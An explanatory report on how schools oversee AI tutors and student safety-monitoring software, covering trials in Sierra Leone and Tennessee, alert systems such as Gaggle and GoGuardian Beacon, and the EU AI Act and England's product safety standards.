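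If a tutor joins only when a student asks, the student has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to say so. Teachers who helped design Lumilo had found that the students who most needed help were the least likely to ask for it. Alerts would help if they were good enough, and Eedi has unusually good data for testing them. It could run the alert system on the 2025 conversations and see how many it flags of the 926 drafts that tutors changed, including the five with factual errors. The test should also include a sample of approved messages, reviewed by someone who had not approved them, because the tutors may have missed mistakes that the alerts should catch.

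## Sierra Leone and Tennessee: AI tutors that answer students directly

A tutor who approves every AI message, as Eedi's tutors did with LearnLM, has little time for anything else, and a teacher with a full class could not do it. Two large trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors whose replies went straight to students. Both found some benefit, although the second result was small and uncertain. If students learn from messages that nobody has approved, schools may not need to supervise AI tutors so closely.

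Test scores can answer only part of that question. A school that relies on such a tutor assumes that students learn from it, that they use it enough to learn, and that somebody would notice if it harmed a student. Checking the last assumption requires a different kind of evidence.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in 48 grade 7 and 8 classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind led the project, and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the students who are learning least, led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. Students could use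 Gemini only in its Guided Learning mode, which is meant to lead them through a problem with questions instead of solving it for them.

All the teachers had one day of training, lasting five to six hours. They learned to run each Gemini lesson in four steps:

1. Introduce the objectives and check what students already know.
2. Have students work with Gemini in pairs, one typing while the other takes notes.
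3. Lead a class discussion of what they learned.
4. Sum up the main points.

Before each lesson, teachers wrote the prompts that students would type first and some questions for the chalkboard. During the pair work, they walked around, kept students on task and helped those who could not phrase a question, but they did not approve any of Gemini's replies. The report doesn't mention a screen for following the chats, so a teacher apparently had to stand beside a tablet to read a chat.

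Teachers could not realistically have approved each of Gemini's replies. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If half of those were Gemini's, each class received about 120 replies per lesson, or nearly three a minute.

Teachers did catch some problems by walking around. One noticed that Gemini had moved from arithmetic to angles and told the student to go back and enter the right topic. In focus groups after the trial, five teachers said that pairs got different questions or examples, which made it hard to guide the whole class. Another teacher described students calling for help "from all angles". One wanted Gemini to produce videos only on request.

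### Who gained

By the end, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The estimate depends on adjusting for starting scores, which were lower in the Gemini classes. Without the adjustment, the gain is 0.216 standard deviations and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjusted figure is better, but the true effect could be quite small.

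In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's Ghahramani (2026) equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain is smaller than that sounds, because the conversion implies that a typical student in a low- or middle-income country gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year. The comparison classes in this trial made almost no measurable progress between the two tests (0.007 SD, with a wide margin of error), so Gemini was compared with lessons from which students seem to have learned little that the test could detect.

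The gain was also very uneven. These figures come from the report's own regressions:

| Students | Estimated gain with Gemini |
|---|---|
| Starting score one SD below average | 0.06 SD |
| Average starting score | 0.25 SD |
| Starting score one SD above average | 0.45 SD |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 SD |

Students who started well behind gained almost nothing. Lumilo had the opposite result, probably because its symbols led teachers to the students who were stuck. In Sierra Leone, at least one teacher went to whichever pairs called them over, and stronger students may know better what to ask. Students' initial reading scores made no detectable difference to how much they gained, although Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading is a barrier and 11 teachers mentioned reading and writing problems.

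The grade 7 result deserves more attention, but I would not conclude from it that Gemini set those students back. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, which is too few for a reliable margin of error.

 

Still, all of the average gain came from grade 8. Neither the report's main text nor Ghahramani's announcement mentions this, though it would matter to a school planning to start with its youngest classes.

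The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. The Gemini classes had tablets or computers, lessons in four planned steps, work in pairs and a class discussion, and the other classes may have had none of these. Google and Fab AI write that the teachers' contributions were "as essential" as Gemini's. The trial did not test that claim, because every class that used Gemini had a teacher-led lesson.

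### NUMI in Tennessee

The second trial isolates the effect of the AI tutor much better, because every student used the same software and only some had the tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested NUMI, a mathematics program built for their project, with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students used it for one class period of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and took a short test roughly a week later.

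When a student logged in, the software randomly selected which of two topics the student would practise, whether the AI tutor was available, and whether a mastery rule applied. Under the rule, students needed three right answers in a row to move on, as in ASSISTments. The later test covered both topics, so the researchers could compare students' results on the topic they had practised with their results on the other.

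After a wrong answer, students without the AI tutor saw a worked solution, while those with it got an interactive walkthrough of the steps. Students with the tutor could also press a "Help me get started" button before trying a question. The tutor then introduced the approach and offered two possible first steps, one of them based on a plausible misconception. After the student chose, it explained which was right and sent the student back to finish the problem alone. The button did not return until the student had attempted two more questions. Hiding the button enforces this limit more reliably than a rule typed by a teacher, which a student might persuade a chatbot to ignore.

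Teachers chose the class period, introduced the activity from a script and helped with technical problems, but the researchers told them not to help with mathematics. This kept differences between teachers from affecting the results, but it also meant that the trial tested an AI tutor with almost no supervision of what it taught.

The AI tutor slowed students down. Without the mastery rule, students who had it completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. After a mistake, though, students with the tutor were more likely to get the next question right.

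A week later, students under the mastery rule who had the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise than those without the tutor. The difference was only marginally significant, and the researchers examined several others, so chance could easily explain it. Without the mastery rule, the AI made no clear difference. These results are modest, but one class period was unlikely to produce large gains. Practising the first exercise added only about 4 points for students with neither the AI nor the rule.

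The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three right answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but on its own it led to no detectable improvement a week later. A teacher who sees "mastered" beside a student's name after such a streak therefore can't assume the student will remember the topic next week.

### Compared with a human tutor

AI tutors look less effective when compared with a person teaching one student. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) describes a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. This is probably the study that Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced the same day, 1 December. The announcement's summary gives no effect size, so we can't tell from it how much better the human tutors did.

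A separate University of Cambridge experiment has a clearer design. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan gave students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college two 20-minute rounds of hard mathematics questions. According to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report, the researchers randomly assigned each student to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor, or a web search with AI features turned off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints instead of answers. The analysis covered 149 students' answers and 154 questionnaires.

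The AI tutor may have helped students keep trying, but human tutors did better at helping them master hard problems and at reducing stress. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that people may be better at motivating and challenging students. Students spent forty minutes on unfamiliar questions, so the study can't show what either kind of tutor would achieve over a year.

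These findings don't contradict the two larger trials, which made different comparisons. The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons, and the Tennessee trial compared the same program with and without AI. Few schools could offer every student a private tutor. But where a school can afford some human tutoring, these findings are a reason not to replace it with an AI tutor.

### Whether students use the tutor

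In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours. The researchers counted hours mainly from attendance records, so a student who sat beside a classmate and never typed could reach 12 hours. Students also did not have to volunteer, because their teacher brought out the tablets and taught the lesson. Ghahramani's comparison with the 5% or so who typically use voluntary educational technology as intended is therefore unfair.

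The high figure still shows that teachers kept running the lessons, and many ran more than the researchers had asked for. But it measures the teachers' commitment at least as much as the students'. There is even less evidence about lasting use from NUMI, because students worked with it for a single period and were told to take part.

When students have more choice about using an AI tutor, many never start. The National Student Support Accelerator cites a study in which 40% to 47% of students never logged in to theirs. Susanna Loeb, who directs the centre, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid research shows AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States.

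Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, did somewhat better when teachers chose the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on its use by 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. About half solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Jing Liu, who led the research, could not rule out that the regular users were more motivated. Two problems a week is also not much practice, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

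Getting students to use a tutor also does not guarantee that they learn from it, as the American trials of check-ins with an AI reading program showed. Besides encouraging students to log in, the teachers in Sierra Leone planned the task and discussed it afterwards, which may be why students there had both high use and better scores.

### Whether anybody would notice harm

The average gain in Sierra Leone makes it unlikely that Gemini confused most students, but we can learn very little from it about rare harm. If one reply in 10,000 had been cruel or dangerous, students would have read about six such replies over the trial, and the average score would have looked the same.

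Google and Fab AI analysed the chats and report that 97.4% of messages were in conversations about the lesson's mathematics, that 76.4% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and that 2.1% gave a direct solution. The direct solutions came to about 1,200 messages, or one for every six conversations. They were most common in the first week, at 7%, when teachers had the least experience of what to look for.

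Another Gemini model did the sorting, and the categories don't cover whether the mathematics was correct. The report gives no count of factual errors or harmful messages. A few mathematics teachers could estimate the error rate by reading a random sample of the existing transcripts.

Those transcripts would be less help in finding a student who had been harmed. The researchers removed identifying details to protect privacy, and different pairs used the same devices in different lessons, so nobody could tell from a worrying chat in the research data whose it was. Nor can anyone use the chats to find out what went wrong for a particular student who fell behind.

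The teacher was best placed to notice, but teachers varied in how well they could have judged what they read. Twelve said that Gemini had taught them something, and one had learned the word "placeholder" from it. This is a benefit in a country with too few qualified teachers, but a teacher who is learning part of the subject from Gemini is poorly placed to correct it on that part. Working in pairs may have given students some protection, since a second student saw every reply. It probably also made them less likely to type anything private.

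Teachers had an even smaller role with NUMI. Students worked silently, and a teacher who followed the instructions had no reason to discuss the tutor's explanations with them. The main outcomes were progress through the assignment, practice, recovery from mistakes and the later test. A wrong explanation could have lowered a student's score on any of these, but no one could have told from the scores that the explanation was the cause.

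Some harm is hard to see, even for a skilled teacher who reads the chats. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse on an exam taken without it. A teacher walking past during practice would have seen them getting answers right. A version with guardrails largely avoided this harm but did not improve exam results.

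Liu's other study, which Barshay contrasts with Goblins, found a similar problem at the University of Maryland. Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, and the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades. Without a comparison class, a professor using the assistant could easily have blamed the lower grades on a weak year group. The university discovered the harm because its provost had asked for a trial before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students.

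A trial with a later test can therefore detect a tutor that leaves students in general knowing less, which a teacher may miss. But a teacher might catch one frightening reply to one student, by reading the screen or noticing the student's face, that the test would not detect. The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee give fair to weak evidence that students can learn from replies nobody has approved. Neither trial compared closer with lighter supervision, so they can't show what a school would lose by supervising less.

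That gap matters for England, where the government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. Schools Week reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers will be. If these pupils are also behind in mathematics, the Sierra Leone results suggest that they may gain least from this kind of tutor unless a teacher goes to them first.

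## Safety alerts: software that tells schools what children type

Many American schools use software that scans what students write on school devices and accounts for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, then tells the school which student wrote it. After the Sierra Leone trial, by contrast, nobody could have traced a worrying chat in the research data to the student who typed it. Gaggle, one of the main suppliers, covers about 6 million students in 1,500 school districts. GoGuardian, another supplier, sells Beacon, which focuses on suicide, self-harm and violence.

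These products divide the work much as Lumilo did, with software picking out a few students and a person deciding how to respond. But a mistaken safety alert can send a police officer to a child's home, whereas a teacher who walks over to a student who isn't stuck wastes only half a minute.

### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Gaggle scans school email, documents, chats and calendar entries at all hours, including when a student logs in to a school account on a personal device. In one part of Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the company tells families that it does not monitor web browsers. In another, it says it monitors web activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. An alert goes through several steps:

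1. The software picks out an item using keywords and machine learning.
2. A Gaggle reviewer reads the item in context and discards it if it looks like a false alarm.
3. A second reviewer judges how serious and urgent the remaining items are.
4. Gaggle emails the school's chosen contacts about a concern that can wait, and phones them about an immediate threat.
5. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems to be in danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

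Gaggle says it analysed about 10 billion items in a year. It also says that 0.0036% of items become incidents that it reports to a school, and that it contacts the police in about 0.41% of those incidents. If these figures describe the same year, they imply that Gaggle reported about 360,000 incidents to schools and contacted the police about 1,500 times.

GoGuardian began with keyword matching, which produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). Beacon now uses models trained on examples labelled by people with experience of mental health risks. It covers searches, web pages, email and popular AI chat sites. An alert gives the student's name, any screenshots, and the student's browsing for 15 minutes before and after the event. Districts can adjust the sensitivity of the alerts, as Lumilo's teachers wanted to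 do with theirs.

GoGuardian's Beacon software sorts alerts about suicide and self-harm into five types. According to the company's *Alert Phases*, only the most serious type, "Active Planning", can go to GoGuardian's reviewers, and only if the district has the round-the-clock service. The company's example of the next most serious type is a student writing "I want to die". No GoGuardian reviewer checks that alert or phones the school about it. School staff get a notification if the district has turned them on for that type, but they may not see it at two o'clock on a Sunday morning.

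For an Active Planning alert, a reviewer calls the first staff member on duty, tries again after a minute, and then works down the escalation list. The last person on the list is the "Last Responder", who is supposed to be reachable at any hour. If nobody answers, everyone on the list gets a voicemail and an email. According to GoGuardian's *Configure a Beacon 24/7 Escalation List*, a district can save a schedule with uncovered hours, when the company sends only emails and texts. GoGuardian does not call parents.

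Many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a Time magazine essay by researchers who had interviewed school staff and parents. In January, Gaggle (2026) announced an alternative service in which its crisis counsellors call a parent at night and the school hears about it on the next school day. That is probably better for most children than a police visit, but the child may be afraid of that parent, and school staff who might know this are asleep when the counsellor calls.

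GoGuardian describes school staff as the "ultimate decision-makers", but those staff are usually counsellors and administrators. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* advises that teachers typically should not be on the call list unless they have mental health training. This is sensible when a student may be suicidal, but a counsellor who has never met her could learn a lot from her teacher, as the alert about the colour-blind student in the Lumilo pilot showed.

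### When a chatbot raises the alarm

A student may also tell a chatbot something that an adult needs to know. Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, screens everything students type. When it detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether the detection is correct. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, if the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, provides a crisis hotline number and helps with a safety plan, while the software emails and texts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

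Asking first gives students a chance to correct a mistake before the school hears about it, which monitoring software does not normally offer. But a frightened student can say no and then wait a day for a person to check. Neolth, a mental health app for schools, is meant to be faster. In the plan for a trial of the app, *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills*, clinicians review each flagged student and notify the school if necessary, all within about 30 minutes. Gaggle says crisis counsellors oversee every conversation in its student chat service, ReachOut.

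Chatbots meant for schoolwork receive such messages too. *MinorBench* (2025) examined 26,525 prompts from a general teaching chatbot and a smaller set from a science class. One student typed, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The message doesn't mention suicide or injury, so a keyword filter would probably miss it, but a teacher who read it would want to talk to the child.

### What districts' records show

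Companies publish little about false alarms, so the best evidence comes from records that journalists obtained. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, examined Gaggle in Vancouver, Washington, and other districts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) later analysed alerts in Lawrence, Kansas. The Minneapolis figures come from reporting by the education news site The 74, which IAPP's *Student monitoring program raises surveillance questions* (2021) summarises.

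| District | Period | Gaggle's alerts | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | A year to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |
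| Minneapolis | Six months | 1,300 | A quarter arose during school hours |

In Lawrence, more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. Students who had kept copies showed that the software was wrong. If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, its reviewers had already read these alerts and passed them on. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

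The districts' alert totals are hard to compare. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, about five times as many as Vancouver, yet its school safety programme received only about 125 alerts a year. Perhaps other staff handled most of Polk's alerts, or the districts used different settings. The totals also don't show how many at-risk students the software missed, because it produces no alert when it misses one.

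Prince and a co-author at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed tens of thousands of results from GoGuardian's broader monitoring of web pages and concluded that false positives heavily outweighed accurate flags. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, mentions flags on the text of Genesis and *Romeo and Juliet*. These results don't measure Beacon's accuracy.

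### Help, punishment and exposure

Some alerts led to help. Gaggle (2021) told US senators in a letter that its system had intercepted emails to a child. The district went to the police, who traced the sender to Michigan and found that he had been grooming several other children. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a school account knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent called this the student's "way of asking for help". According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers told RAND's researchers that alerts had identified students at imminent risk of suicide whom other school programmes would not have found.

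Friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and could not speak to them until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

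Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Anyone who read the chat could see that it was a joke, but the law left them little room to act on that judgment, and human review doesn't protect a student if the reviewer can only pass the alert on.

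Other students lost control of private information. Vancouver accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, because anyone with a link could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password. At least six students had written in these documents about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, and keeps the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly to an alert at night.

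In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, not knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private the student had written. An advocate told the school board that another alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Most staff surveyed during the pilot found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

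### Eighteen true alerts and a hundred false ones

False alarms are common partly because very few students are in immediate danger at any time. As an illustration, suppose a district has 10,000 students, 20 of whom are at real risk of suicide. The software detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The software correctly flags 18 students and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980, or about 100. Only 18 of the 118 alerts, roughly 15%, are true, even though the software classifies about 99% of students correctly. The second column below shows what happens if the false-alarm rate doubles, assuming that staff spend half an hour on each alert.

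| | 1% of other students flagged | 2% of other students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | About 100 | About 200 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 8% |
| Staff time | 59 hours | 109 hours |
| Staff time per true alert | 3.3 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Chance that ten alerts in a row are all false | 19% | 42% |
| Students at risk whom the software misses | 2 | 2 |

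The extra 50 hours don't identify any more students at risk. The effect on trust may be worse, because a counsellor whose last ten alerts were all false will find it hard to read the eleventh carefully. If staff began dismissing a third of the alerts unread, they would miss about six of the 18 true ones. The district would then find 12 of its 20 students at risk, or 60%, even though the software detects 90%.

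A second reader can reduce the school's load but may also cause more students to be missed. Suppose reviewers discard 80% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. The school would receive about 20 false alerts and 16 true ones, but the number of missed students would rise from two to about four. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar choice in a system that checks the quality of educational AI. Its developers accepted some risk of missing failures in return for a shorter queue for their analysts, but that risk is easier to accept with product faults than with children.

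The detection rate in the example is realistic for some current software. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a language-model system on 250 social media posts. The system identified 90% of the posts from a suicide forum, but also flagged about 23% of the posts that counted as safe. Many of the posts counted as safe came from forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, so they were much harder to classify than ordinary homework, and some may have been mislabeled. The result still suggests that false alarms will most affect students who write about their mental health.

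The result in this example also depends on what counts as a true alert. In a national survey that K-12 Dive cites, nearly a third of teenage girls had seriously considered attempting suicide. Suppose the software is meant to find students who would benefit from talking to a counsellor, and the district has 500 of them. With the same error rates, it would correctly flag 450 students and wrongly flag 95, so about 83% of alerts would be true. An alert can therefore be a good reason to talk to a student even when it is a very poor reason to send the police.

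### Whether alerts prevent suicide

The RAND researchers wrote in their essay that no study had checked which flagged students were really at risk, or how many at-risk students the software missed. There was also no documentation of how schools responded or what happened to the students afterwards. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

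A later preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, compared suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 without it. Rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, they were 26% lower in the counties with Beacon, according to GoGuardian, which acknowledges that the researchers drew no causal conclusion. Districts chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that did may also have hired counsellors or started other prevention programmes. The result justifies a better study, but it is not strong enough evidence for a school board to expect 26% fewer suicides.

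GoGuardian also points to Neosho, Missouri. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that the district averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon. The company says there were none in the four years afterwards. The software may have helped, but districts tend to buy it after an unusually bad period, after which deaths would probably have fallen anyway. The company's estimate that Beacon has protected 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020 is even harder to interpret. GoGuardian used the same figure in September 2025 and in documentation dated June 2026.

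RAND recommends that districts track what happens to students after an alert. Districts could also look for missed cases by checking whether the software had flagged students who later needed emergency mental health care. A single district would have too few cases to measure the effect on deaths, but it could learn whether the software was flagging the right students.

### What one saved life can justify

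Many school leaders think the benefit is worth the false alarms. Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 students in the 2020–21 school year, and officials in Lawrence described dozens of cases in which it had detected an immediate danger of suicide or violence, according to Lurye. Anne Costello, a member of Lawrence's school board, defended the software at a 2024 meeting, saying schools sometimes have to consider "the greater good". A counsellor in Vancouver saw some value in false alarms because they let her meet students she didn't know. The Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* describes a staff member who followed up an alert about a student's search and found no danger, but still valued the program because it had let staff intervene at other times.

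This argument is strong when a false alarm leads only to a kind conversation with a student. In the example, a hundred such conversations would be well worth having to prevent even one death. The argument is much weaker when the response is harsher. A teacher told the RAND researchers about a student who was struggling with mental health and was suspended instead of meeting with a counsellor. The researchers warn that alerts could worsen existing racial inequalities in discipline and bring more students of colour into contact with the police. Even a correct alert can do harm if the response is harsh. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations like those in Polk County as traumatic.

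Critics also argue that monitoring discourages students from looking for help. Zoe Reiland, an Owasso student, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious", she said. A Vancouver counsellor thought Gaggle was good at catching suicide risk, but said students find a way around it once they know it is flagging them. If half the at-risk students in the example stopped writing about their feelings on school devices, the software would find nine instead of 18. Some of those who stopped might lose their only private way to look for support, especially if they have no computer of their own.

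Nobody has measured how many deaths the software prevents or how many students stay silent because of it. Schools can tell students and teachers what the software reads, have a trained person check each alert, and call the police only when a life seems to be in immediate danger. They also need enough counsellors to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told the reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor.

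## The rules: what the EU and England require of human oversight in schools

The American districts that bought safety-alert software largely decided for themselves who would read the alerts and what would happen next. European governments have begun to set rules for human oversight. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires it for AI systems that shape important decisions about students, but these duties won't apply until December 2027. England's product safety standards for generative AI (AI that produces text or images) are much more specific about chatbots than the Act is, but the law does not yet require suppliers to meet them.

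Both sets of rules rely on someone at the school to watch, respond to warnings and step in. Neither requires a person to approve each message before a student sees it, as Eedi's tutors did.

### Which classroom software the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by purpose. In education, the list covers software intended to decide who is admitted to a school, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. According to the Act's preamble, such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and badly designed ones can perpetuate discrimination.

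The Act never mentions tutoring software. But its entry on evaluating learning includes cases where the results are "used to steer the learning process", which is close to a description of a mastery rule. On a plain reading, the list works out roughly like this:

| Software | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for school places | Yes | It influences admission |
| Marks exams | Yes | It evaluates what students have learned |
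| Watches for cheating in an online exam | Yes | It monitors students during a test |
| Estimates a student's skills and picks the next topic | Probably | It evaluates learning and steers it |
| Explains topics on request and keeps no estimate of the student | Probably not | It does not evaluate the student |
| Scans students' messages for signs of suicide | Probably not, under the education entries | The monitoring entry covers only tests |

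The last row is surprising, since a false alarm from that software can send the police to a child's home.

The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. The ASSISTments rule of three right answers in a row would therefore probably not count as AI. A tutor that learns its estimates from student data probably would, even though a student held back by either would notice no difference.

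Choosing a student's next equation is far from deciding their career, but a mastery rule makes many such choices in a year, and a student stuck on early units may never reach topics that are on the exam. The Act lets suppliers argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for an assessment that a person makes. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, and a tutor that keeps a running estimate of each student's skills probably profiles them. The Act leaves the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples, which will matter more in practice than a plain reading of the text.

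Schools can also create a high-risk system by accident. A school that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade essays changes what the software is for. Under Article 25, the school could then take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system. Those duties include risk management and technical documentation, which few schools could manage.

### A deadline that moved to December 2027

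The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary from 29 July, reports that the amendments are in force and that the Annex III duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, confirms that this date covers education.

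The delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This makes sense, because a supplier can't easily build a display for "effective" oversight until someone defines "effective". But it leaves students without these protections for another 16 months.

The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, and the Omnibus kept and clarified it. In the Act's original text, these systems come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A state school that buys an existing AI tutor in 2027 could therefore use it for years before the supplier has to add the oversight features.

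Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that looks for distress in typed messages is probably still allowed.

### What a person in charge must be able to do

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to reduce the risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, so the overseer is meant to be a backstop. The article lists what the system must enable that person to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In a class using a tutor, each ability would require something different from the school:

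| Ability | Example in a classroom | What the school would need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | The teacher knows that the tutor counts a request for a hint as a wrong answer | Clear documentation and training on that product |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The teacher questions a "mastered" label when the student can't explain the method | Practice with cases where the software is wrong |
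| Interpret the output correctly | The teacher sees that a misuse alert may have an innocent cause | The student's recent work, shown beside the alert |
| Disregard, override or reverse a decision | The teacher sends a student back for more practice | Notice of the decision, and permission to change it |
| Intervene or stop the system | The teacher switches off the chatbot for one student | A control within easy reach, and other work for the student |

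Some of these, such as a stop button, cost a supplier very little. But a teacher will hesitate to press the button for a whole class if thirty students then have nothing to do, so the school also needs to have a worksheet ready.

A right to override is also of limited use if the teacher doesn't know the software has made a decision. Cognitive Tutor, for example, promoted students without a teacher's approval. The software could list the day's promotions before the next lesson, so the teacher could reverse any that looked wrong.

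Automation bias is harder to deal with, because a teacher can know about it and still trust a label at the end of a long day. Schools would learn more by testing whether teachers catch deliberate mistakes than by asking them to confirm they have read a warning.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In education this would normally be the school or its governing authority, not the individual teacher. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time, although "support" can reasonably include it. A school that gave this job to a teacher with a full timetable, without reducing their other duties, would be interpreting "support" very narrowly.

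Teachers must also be able to use this authority in practice. If a head teacher insists that every class finish the same units by Easter, a teacher who is allowed to slow a student down may not feel free to do so.

### England's standards for chatbots

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, written mainly for suppliers. The latest version, from 19 January 2026, adds sections on students' cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the changes reflect what students said in a consultation, and suspects that many tools in schools do not yet meet the new standards.

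**Filtering.** Products should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including when students misspell words or use other languages. The filter should adjust for a student's age and any special educational needs, and work on students' own phones as well as school devices. Most of this work falls to the supplier, and teachers need to do little during the lesson. But the school needs evidence that the filter works, because staff can't confirm this by typing in a few forbidden words.

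**Monitoring and reporting.** Products should record students' prompts and the replies, and alert a supervisor when a student seeks harmful content or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. Before the product is switched on, the supplier must confirm the contact details of the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. High-risk alerts should reach that person within an agreed time. The school therefore has to decide who responds at night and during school holidays, because even a fast alert is of little use if nobody is on duty to read it.

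These alerts are about harm, so a chatbot that teaches the wrong way to divide fractions would not trigger one. A teacher would need some other way to find out.

**Cognitive development.** By default, products should not give final answers or full solutions. They should start with hints, ask the student to try a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often students ask the software to do their thinking for them and how much of that thinking it does.

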